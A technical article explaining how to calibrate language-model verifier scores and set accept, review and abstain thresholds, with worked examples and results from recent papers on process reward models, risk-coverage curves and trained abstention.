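*Temperature scaling* fixes *b* at zero and divides the log-odds by a number *T*, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5. No temperature can move a score across 0.5. In the example, the best-fitting *T* is about 1.57. It lowers band D's score only from 0.60 to 0.56, although 30% of the band's traces are correct. Temperature scaling therefore works well for a verifier whose scores are too extreme in both directions, but poorly for one that scores everything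 too high.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises. It sorts the traces by score and uses each trace's label, 0 or 1, as a first estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one for the scores just below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both the average of their labels. It repeats this until the estimates never fall as the score rises. If the upper half of band B were 88% correct and the lower half 92%, isotonic regression would merge the halves and give all 300 traces an estimated probability of 0.90.

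The result is a step function that can follow almost any rising curve, but each step is estimated only from the traces that fall in it. With 100 labels in the example's proportions, band D would have 10 traces, and its estimate would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. The steps at the ends are especially risky. If the 15 highest-scoring labelled traces are all correct, the map assigns a probability of exactly 1 to every later trace that scores as high, and the first wrong one makes the log loss infinite.

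| Band | Raw score | Share correct | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| ECE | 0.095 | | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0 |

Isotonic regression gets a zero because its map reproduces the same shares that the table checks it against, so the zero is not evidence that the map is accurate. An operator has to test any map on traces that were not used to fit it.

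### When calibration changes a decision

Suppose an operator accepts every trace with a score of at least 0.9. Using the raw scores, the operator accepts bands A, B and C, which contain 900 traces, 98 of them wrong, for a selective error of 10.9%. Using the calibrated scores (the share correct in each band), the operator accepts only bands A and B, which contain 700 traces, 38 of them wrong, for a selective error of 5.4%.

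Calibration has not made the verifier better at telling correct traces from wrong ones. A raw cutoff of 0.95 would have accepted the same 700 traces. If a map *g* is strictly increasing, then *s* ≥ *t* exactly when *g*(*s*) ≥ *g*(*t*), so every cutoff on the raw scale has an equivalent on the calibrated scale. The ranking, the AUC and the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective error against coverage, therefore stay the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when *a* is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, which remove some possible cutoffs, but it never reverses the order of two traces.

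An operator with one model, one task and one verifier can skip calibration if they set the cutoff by counting wrong traces in a labelled set, because the count already shows how often traces with each raw score are wrong.

Calibration matters when the cutoff is set independently of the scores. For example, if the costs of errors and reviews imply that an answer is worth accepting only when it is at least 90% likely to be correct, answers that score 0.9 need to be correct about 90% of the time.

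It also matters when one cutoff serves several tasks, models or groups of users. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran their model on 1,024 answers in each of five areas and checked the answers to which it gave a raw score above 0.9:

| Task | Answers scored above 0.9 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 224 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 197 | 91% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 128 | 87% |
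| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49 | 76% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 487 | 74% |

The same cutoff gives a selective error of 6% on general knowledge and 26% on code. Pooling all five tasks gives about 17%, which isn't close to the error on any of them. Separate maps for each task would fix this and improve the combined ranking. For example, a code answer with a raw score of 0.95 might drop below a general-knowledge answer with a score of 0.92. A single increasing map couldn't do this because it keeps answers in the order of their raw scores.

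### Process reward models that overestimate success

Park and colleagues studied how well a verifier's score for a partly written trace predicts whether the model will reach a correct answer. They had six small open models write solutions to mathematics problems, and estimated the true chance of success after each step by repeatedly continuing the solution from that point. The main verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

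On MATH500, a set of problems similar to those used for calibration, its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 depending on which model had written the solution. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Nearly all of this error came from scores that were too high. The worst case was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for which overestimation accounted for 97% of the Brier score.

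Some of the overestimation comes from the verifier's design. As Park and colleagues point out, the chance of success depends on which model continues the trace, but the verifier's input doesn't identify that model. A verifier trained to judge whether steps are correct may also rightly give a high score to a sound first step in a solution that a weak model will never finish.

The error matters when a program uses the score as a probability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. This is 2 when *p* is 0.9, and 21 when *p* is 0.2. If the score is 0.9 but the true probability is 0.2, the program stops after two attempts, which have a 36% chance of producing at least one success.

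Park and colleagues saw this happen when they allowed their program up to 64 attempts per problem. With uncalibrated scores, the program made barely more than one attempt on average, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 22.8% of the MATH500 problems, about the same as with a single attempt. With recalibrated scores, the program made about 41 attempts and solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64. The improvement wasn't due to calibration alone, because the recalibrated version also used a deliberately low estimate of the chance of success.

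Temperature scaling and isotonic regression often helped with weak models, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. Both methods use only the score, so they assign the same probability to every trace scored 0.8, even if that score corresponds to a 75% chance of being correct on a routine problem and 10% on a hard one. Park and colleagues instead retrained the verifier's last layer, which can use information about the problem and the steps so far, on continuations from 500 problems. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, this cut the ECE from 0.51 to 0.07.

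One of their best results also shows that a low ECE can mean little. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, retraining lowered the ECE to 0.004. But that model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt, so a verifier that scored every trace close to zero would have a similarly low ECE. When Park and colleagues weighted all bins equally, regardless of how many traces each held, the error was still 0.13.

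### What a hundred labels can fix

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested step scores on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Calibrating on 100 labels reduced their model's step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. The AUC stayed at 0.972, as it should under an increasing map. (A "label" here appears to be a whole marked solution, with about five steps on average, so the hundred contain nearly 500 step judgements.)

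The underlying language model improved even more, from 0.211 to 0.015, and a process reward model trained for this task reached 0.012. A small labelled set therefore made all three almost equally well calibrated. Their Brier scores still differed, at 0.041 for the decision model, 0.051 for the process reward model and 0.058 for the underlying language model. Labels can correct the scale of a verifier's scores, but they can't make those scores better at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones.

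Calibration fitted on one task doesn't always carry over to another. For whole answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 mathematics answers and applied the same two parameters to other tasks. On code, the ECE fell only from 0.162 to 0.142. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers reduced it to 0.090, which is still far from calibrated. They attribute the remaining overconfidence to information the verifier lacks, since a model that reads code without running it may miss the rare input that makes a test fail. For the plain language model, the scaling fitted on mathematics made calibration worse in all four other areas, raising the ECE on instruction following from 0.20 to 0.30.

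A map may not hold even within mathematics. The same map was slightly underconfident on a small model's answers to a broad range of problems, but overconfident on problems that this model usually failed, where the average score was 0.28 and only 17% of the answers were correct. The scores still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89.

A change in difficulty alone can cause this. Suppose the verifier in the running example still scores correct and wrong traces as it did before, but the problems get harder and the share of correct traces drops from 83.2% to 50%. Band B, which holds 32% of the correct traces and 18% of the wrong ones, is now 64.5% correct, but its calibrated score is still 0.90.

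These results come from one preprint by the company that built the decision model, so the comparison with other verifiers needs independent confirmation. It is easier to believe that two fitted numbers can correct a verifier's scale on familiar material but fail on unfamiliar material, because Park and colleagues found the same in experiments with other verifiers.

### Stated confidence and checked facts

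The simplest way to verify a model's output is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared this stated confidence with a "trust score". A program extracts claims from the model's output, such as a molecular formula or the energy of a crystal, and checks them against scientific databases. The trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. The tests used four large models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, so they help check whether results from small models also hold for large ones.

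On 958 items that had both scores, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.139 and the trust score had an ECE of 0.093. The models' average confidence (0.87) was only 0.04 above their accuracy (0.83), so uniform overconfidence can't explain an ECE of 0.139. Confidence must have been too high for some answers and too low for others, so subtracting a few points from every score would not help much.

Polat and colleagues then recalibrated the trust score and measured the result on 484 items held back for the purpose. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.111 to 0.060, while isotonic regression reached only 0.088. That is the order one would expect with a few hundred labels, though a single data set can't establish a rule, and the trust score takes only a few distinct values because most outputs contain few checkable claims. (The starting point was 0.111 and not 0.093, because the two figures come from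 different sets of items.)

The Brier score improved from 0.121 to 0.111. Because 81% of the items were correct, always predicting 0.81 would have scored 0.154, so the trust score also adds information. Its coverage is limited because it exists only when an answer contains a claim that the program can extract and find in a database. Polat and colleagues could extract a crystal's symmetry class from just 54% of the relevant outputs.

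### The same cutoff before and after calibration

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, measured the effect of changing only the scores while keeping the cutoff fixed. The test used three open models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and the harder MuSiQue. For each question, Chhikara recorded the model's answer and stated confidence with no documents, then after each of three fixed batches of documents.

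A simple program then replayed these records. It gave the current answer if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise fetched the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after the third batch, it abstained at 0.3 or lower and referred anything in between to a more resource-intensive check. Chhikara ran the replay once with the raw confidence and once with confidence recalibrated by isotonic regression. Both runs used the same recorded answers and documents, so any difference in results came from the scores.

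Calibration raised the accuracy of the answers given in all six combinations of model and question set, by 15.8 to 41.0 percentage points. It also lowered coverage, the share of questions answered, by 4.9 to 92.4 points in all six, and added between one and three retrievals per question. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA and fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue. Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue had the largest drop in coverage, from 99.7% to 7.3%. Its accuracy on the answers given rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%.

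The isotonic map never reverses an order, so none of this came from a better ranking. The calibrated cutoff of 0.7 is the same as some higher cutoff on the raw confidence, and calibration found that cutoff without a search. Whether the stricter cutoff is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and Chhikara assigns no value to either.

Accuracy at the calibrated 0.7 also fell short of 70% in two of the six cases, both on MuSiQue (45.5% and 59.5%). Chhikara fitted one map per model on both question sets together, and three quarters of the fitting questions came from HotpotQA. Without documents, Mistral answered 39% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 11% of MuSiQue questions. The same stated confidence corresponded to different accuracies on the two sets, and a shared map could only average them.

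The other problem was that Chhikara fitted the maps on answers given without any documents. On new questions answered the same way, the maps cut the ECE from between 0.26 and 0.44 to 0.025 or less. They still helped after one or two batches of documents, but after three, calibrated confidence was worse than raw confidence for all three models. With three batches, Mistral's stated confidence was above 0.9 for most of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. The map lowered that confidence to 0.56 on average because answers given that confidently without documents had often been wrong.

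Each document an agent reads or action it takes changes its situation, so a map from scores to probabilities fitted at the start of a task needs checking at later stages. Chhikara's figures are limited because a language model judged the answers without human checks, and because the fixed batches always included useful documents, which a live search might not find.

### How reliable is the probability itself?

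A calibrated score estimates how likely the current answer is to be correct. It doesn't predict whether more work would change the answer, and Chhikara concludes that the decision to retrieve needs a separate estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* partly provides one with a process reward model that returns two numbers for each step, the usual estimated chance of success (μ) and a measure of how firmly the evidence supports that estimate (κ).

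Together, μ and κ describe a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with mean μ and standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). If μ is 0.8, a κ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.18, and a κ of 99 gives 0.04. The training data record how many of 16 continuations from each step reached the right answer. The usual method trains the verifier to predict the ratio, such as 12/16, as though it were exact. This method instead trains the verifier to give the observed count a high probability, so it can represent uncertainty with a wider distribution.

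The paper reports tests of the method on four benchmarks of mathematics problems with images. The verifier chose one of 16 solutions to each problem, using both the average μ and the number of very uncertain steps. Averaged over the benchmarks, final accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data, depending on the underlying model. This is evidence that the method ranks solutions better, but an operator would still have to check against labels whether a μ of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct.

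The second number should make no difference when the operator is only choosing whether to accept or withhold an answer. If the estimate averages 0.8, the trace has an 80% chance of being correct whether the distribution around 0.8 is narrow or wide. Reliability matters when the operator can get more information, because another look may change an uncertain 0.8 a lot but probably won't change a firm one much. When the paper's program used both numbers to decide where to spend further attempts, it generated 17% to 34% fewer tokens than the standard 16 attempts, and accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark. A version that estimated uncertainty from an ordinary verifier's score alone was less accurate in every test and usually used more computation.

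## How much abstention a lower error rate costs

Unless a verifier ranks every correct trace above every wrong one, an operator who withholds wrong answers must withhold some correct ones too. The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective error against coverage, shows how many. In the running example, suppose the operator starts by accepting everything and then withholds one band at a time:

| Bands accepted | Coverage | Selective error | Wrong traces newly withheld | Correct traces newly withheld | Correct lost per wrong removed |
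|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 16.8% | | | |
| A, B, C | 90% | 10.9% | 70 | 30 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 70% | 5.4% | 60 | 140 | 2.3 |
| A | 40% | 2.0% | 30 | 270 | 9.0 |

Most answers in band D are wrong, so withholding them removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Lowering the error rate from 5.4% to 2.0% means withholding nine correct answers for every wrong one, and coverage drops by 30 percentage points.

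Accepting a random portion of a band gives the points on the curve between these four. Accepting bands A and B and a random half of band C, for example, gives 80% coverage, and 68 of the 800 accepted traces are wrong (8.5%).

### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the selective error averaged over all levels of coverage:

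AURC = ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*, where *r*(*c*) is the selective error at coverage *c*

In the example, the area is 0.051. Random scores would give an area of 0.168, because the selective error would stay at 16.8% at every level of coverage. Even a perfect ranking would give an area of 0.015, because only 832 of the 1,000 traces are correct and accepting more than that means accepting some wrong ones. The area therefore depends on the model's error rate as well as the verifier's ranking, so it is a poor way to compare verifiers tested on different answers.

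Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use an equivalent formula that gives each wrong trace a weight according to its rank. If a wrong trace is *r*-th from the bottom among *N* traces, its weight is

1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1)

and the area is the sum of these weights divided by *N*. With 1,000 traces, the weight is 0.001 at the bottom of the ranking, about 0.69 in the middle and about 7.5 at the top. One mistake at the very top counts as much as eleven in the middle, which is the imbalance that Traub and colleagues object to.

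Two verifiers with the same area can also perform differently at the threshold the operator will use. Suppose a second verifier sorts the same 1,000 traces into four bands of the same sizes, but the bands contain 13, 15, 55 and 85 wrong traces instead of 8, 30, 60 and 70.

| Coverage | Selective error, first verifier | Selective error, second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
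| 90% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| AURC | 0.051 | 0.051 |

For a target error rate of 5%, the second verifier is better, with 73% coverage against 64%. For a target of 2%, the first verifier allows 40% coverage and the second can't meet the target. An operator who already knows the target should compare verifiers at that target and ignore the area.

### Error at the cutoff and error above it

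When the operator accepts bands A and B, the lowest calibrated score among the accepted traces is 0.90. This score corresponds to a 10% error rate among traces right at the cutoff, called the *marginal* error. Only 5.4% of all accepted answers are wrong, because that average includes the safer traces in band A.

With calibrated scores, selective error is one minus the average score of the accepted traces. A cutoff of *p* therefore guarantees only that selective error is no higher than 1 − *p*. Luo and colleagues give the example of a cutoff of 0.8, which keeps the error below 20%. In the running example, the same cutoff accepts bands A and B, whose average score is (400 × 0.98 + 300 × 0.90)/700, or 0.946. The error is therefore 5.4%, about a quarter of that limit.

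Setting the cutoff at 0.95 to get a selective error of 5% wastes coverage. The operator will accept only band A, which gives 2.0% error at 40% coverage, when 64% coverage was possible within the 5% target.

The marginal error is still the right figure for deciding whether to accept one more trace. Extending coverage from 70% to 90% raises the average error by only 5.5 points, even though 30% of the added answers are wrong.

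### When a higher threshold makes the error worse

Raising the threshold on calibrated scores removes the traces least likely to be correct, so selective error never rises except by chance. If the scores rank traces badly, a higher threshold may remove traces that are wrong less often than the rest, which raises the error.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, prove that error falls steadily as coverage is reduced if the confidence score ranks cases correctly. Their own results show that error may not fall steadily if the score ranks them incorrectly. Their system splits a scientific claim or question into conditions, and a separate model checks each condition against the evidence. The confidence score is the widest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition, so one clear-cut condition can produce a high score even if the evidence on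 the others is weak.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the model flan-t5-large's error rose from 44.0% at full coverage to 45.1% at 90% and 46.3% at 80%. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, also had a higher error at 80% coverage than at full coverage. The reported accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests only about 200 questions, so any single rise may be chance. All six models also shared the same checker. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, abstaining based on the same score lowered flan-t5-large's error from 60.5% at full coverage to 49.6% at 80%.

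The curve is noisiest at its left end, where few traces are accepted. If the operator accepts 20 traces, one more mistake raises the error rate by five percentage points. An operator who keeps raising the threshold to reach a very low error rate may therefore choose a point where the rate is low by chance, which is one reason to use the statistical bounds covered later.

### The least abstention any score could achieve

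The best possible verifier would withhold only wrong traces. Suppose a share *b* of all traces is wrong and the operator withholds a share *a*, all of them wrong. Then *b* − *a* of the original traces are accepted and wrong, out of 1 − *a* accepted. To meet a target *t*, the operator needs

(*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) ≤ *t*

and solving for *a* gives

*a* ≥ (*b* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

No score can do better than one that withholds only incorrect traces, since withholding a correct trace never lowers the error rate. To reduce the error rate from 16.8% to 5.4%, the operator must therefore withhold at least 0.114/0.946, or 12%, of the traces. With the verifier in the example, the operator must withhold 30%.

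| Target selective error | Least possible abstention | Abstention in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | 6.6% | 10% |
| 5.4% | 12.0% | 30% |
| 2.0% | 15.1% | 60% |

The minimum abstention rate rises slowly as the target error rate falls, and even an error rate of zero would require withholding only the 16.8% of traces that are wrong. Nearly all the abstention under a strict target therefore comes from imperfect ranking. At an error rate of 5.4%, a better verifier could recover up to 18 percentage points of coverage, but reducing abstention below 12% would require a model that makes fewer mistakes.

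Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, extends the bound to outputs that can be partly wrong. An example is entity recognition, where a model has to list the people, places and organisations in a text and may find three out of four. Each output then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the minimum becomes

(*b* − *t*)/(*M* − *t*)

where *b* is the average loss and *M* is the largest loss that any output can have. If *M* is below 1, each withheld output removes less error, so the operator has to withhold more of them. With an average loss of 0.24 and a target of 0.10, the minimum is 15.6% if the worst outputs are entirely wrong and 35% if they are only half wrong.

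In Kotte's tests, the extension made no practical difference. On every data set for entity recognition, question answering and classification, some outputs were entirely wrong, so *M* was 1 and the formula reduced to the simpler one. *M* was below 1 only for structured data extraction, where the error was already below the target. Kotte calls the algebra elementary and credits the optimal rules behind it to the older literature on rejection.

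On CoNLL, a standard entity-recognition data set, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24, so any method must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% error target. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.42, the minimum was 35.6%. On Natural Questions, the hardest data set, five small and medium-sized models had an average error of 80.4%, so even a perfect verifier would have to withhold 78.2% of their answers.

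Partly wrong outputs can increase the abstention required. If every output had a loss of exactly 0.24, no choice of outputs could bring the average down to 0.10. Kotte therefore divides the abstention that a given score requires into three parts: the minimum above, an extra amount because the errors are spread thinly over many outputs, and another because the score ranks outputs imperfectly. For right-or-wrong outcomes the second part is zero, so the 18 extra points in the running example are all due to ranking.

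An operator can calculate the minimum abstention rate from the base error rate alone, before building a verifier. If that minimum is higher than users would tolerate, a better score won't help. A low minimum is less informative, because the verifier may still rank outputs too poorly to get near it.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured how much a different score can change the curve while the answers stay the same. It tested five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice datasets. ARC-Challenge has hard science questions from school exams, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

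The baseline confidence, LL-AVG, came from the probabilities the model assigned to each option's words, averaged over the option's length. The model's answer was the option with the highest average. For *self-verification*, a second prompt showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct. The new confidence was the probability the model assigned to "True" rather than "False".

The clearest improvement was with Qwen-7B:

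| Questions | Score | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 80% | Error at 50% | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | LL-AVG | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.009 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.398 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | LL-AVG | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.004 |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.471 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.003 |

On ARC-Challenge, the baseline score was almost useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Withholding half of them lowered the error rate by less than four percentage points. With self-verification, withholding half lowered the error rate by more than two thirds, and coverage at a 10% error rate rose from under 1% to 46.3%.

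Under the minimum-abstention formula, with 39.8% of answers wrong, even a perfect score would leave an error rate of 24.8% at 80% coverage. Self-verification reached 27.1%, and about nine in ten of the answers it withheld were wrong. At a 10% error rate, coverage could be at most 67%, even with a perfect score.

On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage fell by five points, but the model could not reach 10% error at any useful coverage. Some other models did worse than the baseline. TinyLlama, the smallest, tended to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones (an AUC of 0.363), so abstaining on its least confident answers raised the error from 73.5% to 77.5% at 80% coverage. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the opening of the verification prompt changed the AUC from 0.548 to 0.620. One possible explanation is that a model can detect an error in its reasoning more easily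 than a false claim it has learned, but Phalod notes that the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to test this.

LL-SUM is an alternative to self-verification that takes less compute because it needs no second prompt. It adds up the log-probabilities of an option's words without dividing by length. On ARC-Challenge, its AURC for Qwen-7B was 0.154, close to self-verification's 0.143. LL-SUM had the lower error at 80% coverage (0.235 against 0.271) but the higher error at 50% (0.148 against 0.121).

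LL-SUM also chooses some different answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Its 23.5% error at 80% coverage is below the 24.8% that a perfect score could achieve on the LL-AVG answers, so more of its answers must have been correct before any abstention. On TruthfulQA, LL-SUM was clearly better for Qwen-7B, with 11.8% coverage at 10% error. Phalod's results cover only small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether larger models check longer answers more reliably.

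### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train the model to say that it doesn't know, instead of thresholding a score. R-Tuning does this by training on questions marked as beyond the model's knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

A model trained this way has one coverage and one selective error, so it appears on the graph as a point rather than a curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that the only fair test is to adjust the rival method's threshold until both answer the same share of questions. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer mistakes and the second gives more correct answers, but neither fact shows which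 is better at abstaining, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

At matched coverage, a method can have a lower error for two reasons. It may answer more questions correctly, or it may withhold more of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with the formula

*r* = *b*/*c* − *G*(answering) − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*(distinguishing)

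where *b* is the original model's base error rate and *c* is coverage. *G*(answering) is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into correct ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*(distinguishing) is the share of withheld questions that the original model had answered wrongly.

In the running example at 70% coverage, *b*/*c* is 0.24. *G*(answering) is zero because the answers don't change, and *G*(distinguishing) is 0.433 because 130 of the 300 withheld traces are wrong. The formula gives an error rate of 0.24 − 0.186 = 0.054, or 5.4%. If training corrected a net 14 answers without changing the quality of the abstentions, the error rate would fall by two percentage points, to 3.4%.

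Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained. A threshold on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, did equally well at 84.6%. A threshold on ordinary word probabilities reached only 59.5%. TruthRL still had the lower error rate because its training had also improved its answers, by about 5 points on average.

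They therefore trained the same models for accuracy alone and then set a threshold on a probe of the models' internal activations. At matched coverage, this combination had a lower average error than all three trained methods they tested:

| Trained method | Average error of trained method | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
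| TruthRL (standard reward) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The combination narrowly beat TruthRL, winning 17 of 27 comparisons across three settings of TruthRL's reward, with an average advantage of 1.5 points. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. An operator who can't retrain the model for accuracy would have done worse with a threshold than with TruthRL.

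The clearer advantage of a threshold is that an operator can change it in seconds if a client asks for a lower error rate. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings. The probe needs labelled answers, though, and new ones after each round of training, because accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

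Luo and colleagues also argue for training, but their method leaves the threshold in place and trains the model to state a confidence that ranks its answers well. Each answer in a training batch earns a reward if it is correct and an equal penalty if it is wrong. The size of the reward or penalty is the AURC weight for the answer's confidence rank, so a confident mistake is penalized far more heavily than a hesitant one.

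Luo and colleagues compared training for ranking with training for accuracy alone and with a method that also rewards calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotPotQA and tested on similar questions, training for ranking gave an AURC of 0.44 (lower is better), against 0.56 for accuracy training and 0.51 for the calibration method. The calibration method had by far the lowest calibration error (0.05 against 0.24) but was worse than training for ranking at choosing which questions to answer. They conclude that developers who want good abstention should train for ranking directly.

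Their medical test shows that a lower AURC doesn't necessarily make a system useful. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all the models answered 57% to 59% correctly, and the target was 75%. Even a confidence score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would need to withhold 21% to 24% of the answers to reach that target. The model trained for ranking withheld 97%, and 30 of the 38 answers it gave were correct (78.9%). With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 90%, so the test can't confirm that the model meets the target. The calibration method got 13 of its 18 answers right and missed the target, but would have met it with 14 right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a lower AURC doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular target.

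According to both studies, training a model for accuracy can make its confidence less reliable. Zhang and colleagues address this by fitting a new probe from outside the model, while Luo and colleagues change the training reward. Neither study compares the two methods. An operator with access only to a finished model's outputs can't use either one, and has to rely on scores such as semantic entropy or those from a separate verifier.

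## Setting the two thresholds from costs and reviewer capacity

The risk-coverage curve shows how much coverage an operator gives up for each reduction in error. To choose a point on it, the operator also has to know how bad each outcome is. Let *W* be the cost of accepting a wrong trace, *R* the cost of a review and *A* the cost of withholding a correct trace. We assume that accepting a correct trace or withholding a wrong one has no cost and, for now, that reviewers make no mistakes.

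If a trace has a calibrated probability *p* of being correct, the expected costs are

- accept: *W*(1 − *p*)
- review: *R*
- abstain: *Ap*

and the operator picks the cheapest. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when *W*(1 − *p*) < *R*, and abstaining is cheaper than reviewing when *Ap* < *R*, so

accept threshold = 1 − *R*/*W*, abstain threshold = *R*/*A*

Without review, the operator should accept when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *A*) and abstain otherwise. At that threshold, both actions have an expected cost of *WA*/(*W* + *A*), and at any other probability the better action costs less than this. A review that costs *WA*/(*W* + *A*) or more therefore never lowers the expected cost, so there is no review band.

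Suppose in the running example a wrong answer costs $20, a review $2.50 and a withheld correct answer $5. The accept threshold is then 0.875 and the abstain threshold is 0.5.

| Band | Probability correct | Accept | Review | Abstain | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | $0.40 | $2.50 | $4.90 | Accept |
| B | 0.90 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 | Accept |
| C | 0.70 | $6.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 | Review |
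| D | 0.30 | $14.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 | Abstain |

The operator accepts 700 traces, reviews 200 and withholds 100. Accepting 38 wrong traces costs $760, reviewing 200 traces costs $500, and withholding 30 correct traces costs $150, for a total of $1,410.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | $3,360 |
| Review everything | $2,500 |
| Accept bands A and B, withhold the rest | $1,610 |
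| Two thresholds | $1,410 |

Most of the saving over accepting everything comes from withholding the right traces. Review saves only another $200, because it is $1 cheaper than abstention for each trace in band C. If each review cost $4, no traces would be sent to review.

Only the ratios between the costs affect the thresholds. Here a wrong answer (*W*) is as bad as eight reviews, and a lost correct answer (*A*) is as bad as two. Without review, only the ratio of *W* to *A* matters. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts from four utilities, for trusting or not trusting a correct or a wrong output, and reduces them to a single number that is also the threshold. Since *W* is four times *A* here, the threshold is 0.8.

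The rule also assumes that withholding a trace causes a loss only when the trace is correct. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) instead charges a fixed price for every abstention, which makes sense if users are equally annoyed to get no answer whether or not it would have been correct. Abstention and perfect review then each cost a fixed amount at every score, so operators should use the cheaper one for every trace they don't accept, and they need only one threshold.

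### The two-threshold theorem

Kiyani and colleagues state the general result in slightly different terms. They set the cost of a review to 1 and minimise

share reviewed + λ₁ × false-accept rate + λ₂ × share of correct traces withheld

Their theorem, that two thresholds are enough if the verifier's score *s* is calibrated, holds for any non-negative λ₁ and λ₂. If *b* is the base error rate, the lowest achievable cost is

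*V* = E[min{1, λ₁(1 − *s*)/*b*, λ₂*s*/(1 − *b*)}]

where E is the average over all traces. The three terms are the costs of reviewing, accepting and withholding a trace with score *s*. The accept threshold is 1 − *b*/λ₁ and the abstain threshold is (1 − *b*)/λ₂, as long as the first is at least as high as the second. Sharp scores lower *V*, because near 0 or 1 one of the last two terms is small.

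The running example fits this form with λ₁ = 8 × 0.168 = 1.344 and λ₂ = 2 × 0.832 = 1.664. The formula gives *V* = 0.564, so the average trace costs as much as 0.564 reviews. At $2.50 a review, that is $1,410 per thousand traces.

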